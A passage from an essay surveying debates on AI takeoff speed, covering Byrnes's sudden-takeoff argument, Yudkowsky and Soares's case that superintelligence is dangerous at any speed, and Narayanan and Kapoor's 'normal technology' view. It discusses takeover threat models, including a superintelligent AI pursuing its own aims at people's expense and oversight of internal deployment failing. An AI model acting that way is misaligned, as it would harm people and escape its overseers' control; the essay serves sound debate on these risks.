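The present concern about rapid progress is arguably the slow takeoff of Christiano and Davidson with better data, since they already expected a whole industry to make the improvements over several years. Their models don't cover the fear of lost oversight, because they were about how fast AI improves. Davidson's simulation would give the same result whether the staff understood every experiment or none of them.

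### Byrnes: a sudden takeoff from somewhere else

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that most people are wrong to focus on language models. He thinks these models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually find a different kind of algorithm that learns more like the human brain. His main evidence is that people invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design that has barely changed since they lived on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core which nobody has yet discovered.

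He guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card. Going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. The change could take up to two years or happen within a single training run. He thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

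Byrnes uses Bostrom's formula to explain the disagreement. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models think AI will be hard to improve, but they expect the effort going into it to grow even faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will be easy to improve, so takeoff would be very short even without a great increase in effort, and recursive self-improvement would only shorten it further.

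If he is right, most of the proposed remedies would fail. Tens of thousands of people around the world could train such a system, so inspecting a few companies' data centres would achieve little. There might be no internal deployment to monitor, because superintelligence could arrive while its developers were still testing. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who are trying to replace those models and can present their own work as the safer alternative.

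The argument is weakest where it infers that because the algorithm is simple, very little work will be needed. The basic recipe for a language model is also simple, yet making it useful took years of research and a huge amount of hardware. A new algorithm might also work alongside language models, which would make the change more gradual. His hardware estimate relies on his own view of what the brain computes, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

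Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a software library or a search engine. OpenAI's Astra has since solved ten open problems in mathematics, which suggests that language models can do more. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so this doesn't show that AI could find a new theory of learning, but it makes it more plausible that AI agents will help find the next kind of AI. If they do, automated research would be the route to the takeoff Byrnes fears. In 2025 he said he wasn't sure he cared about this possibility, because he regarded the world before that discovery as the lesser problem.

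Byrnes has since changed his wording more than his forecast. In an interview with Liron Shapira in early 2026, he said he supposed he was surprised by how much language models could do, and that he had been wrong to say they would "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs haven't plateaued either, and they still can't do most things. He still expected the next kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. He said he was glad that other people were working on the safety of language models.

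### Yudkowsky and Soares: dangerous at any speed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an intelligence explosion. *Yudkowsky and Soares’ Book Is Empty*, a hostile review, quotes them as calling it "a possibility and indeed an expectation". But they hold that the danger doesn't depend on one. In their view, developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting, and an AI far more capable than people would pursue its aims at people's expense. They think it would matter little whether humans built it over thirty years or other AI systems built it in a month.

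Yudkowsky and Soares think all four combinations of automation and speed end in disaster if they continue for long enough, and that better oversight only delays it. They disagree with people like Pachocki about what people could do with the extra time. Pachocki thinks alignment research has tended to advance along with AI, so careful development could teach people how to make later systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment methods will fail on the first system powerful enough for failure to be fatal. Current evidence can't settle this, because every model so far has been weak enough for its developers to correct it after it fails.

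According to the review, the authors use the intelligence explosion to avoid explaining how anyone could build a superintelligence, since the machines are supposed to do it. This is a reasonable complaint about any argument in which AI supplies the missing steps. It is weaker than it would have been ten years ago, because labs now routinely build capable systems they don't understand.

Soares's criticism of *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 fits this view. He treats runaway automated research as a deadline for stopping AI development, though he thinks superintelligence would be deadly even if it were built without such research.

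### Narayanan and Kapoor: slow change outside the lab

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the expectation of sudden change. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and object to treating AI as a separate species. Doubts about an intelligence explosion are also common outside Silicon Valley. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that most people in China didn't think one was possible, and that companies there just wanted to use AI to make money.

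In his July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan compared AI to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line, and to change training, hiring and labour law to match. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar period of adaptation, and says it has barely started even in software engineering. His team also found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

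Narayanan has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. O'Reilly reported earlier that he and Kapoor did not expect its arrival to be an exception to slow adoption. In July, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, although he wasn't very worried about it. He argued that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. A lab might use AI to make its models much faster and cheaper, because a computer can check those gains, without getting any closer to human creativity. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

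This is a strong argument against expecting an automated lab to transform the whole economy within months, but it is much weaker for harms that begin inside the lab. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to Claude in under two years, so adoption isn't slow everywhere. A cyberattack can also cause harm without anyone redesigning a factory first.

Narayanan's views on oversight are closer to the warnings than his reputation suggests. He cautions researchers against treating agents as black boxes and against delegating work they haven't learned to do themselves, because they could lose the skills they have. He thinks automating peer review would give AI systems control over the direction of research. He also says a world in which AI owned and ran companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned.

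Narayanan believes people can prevent this by choosing how to use AI. He expects their work to shift from building systems to evaluating them, much as the crew of a modern ship steers and navigates instead of rowing. The same shift is possible in frontier labs, but competition gives them a reason to cut the time their agents spend waiting for people.
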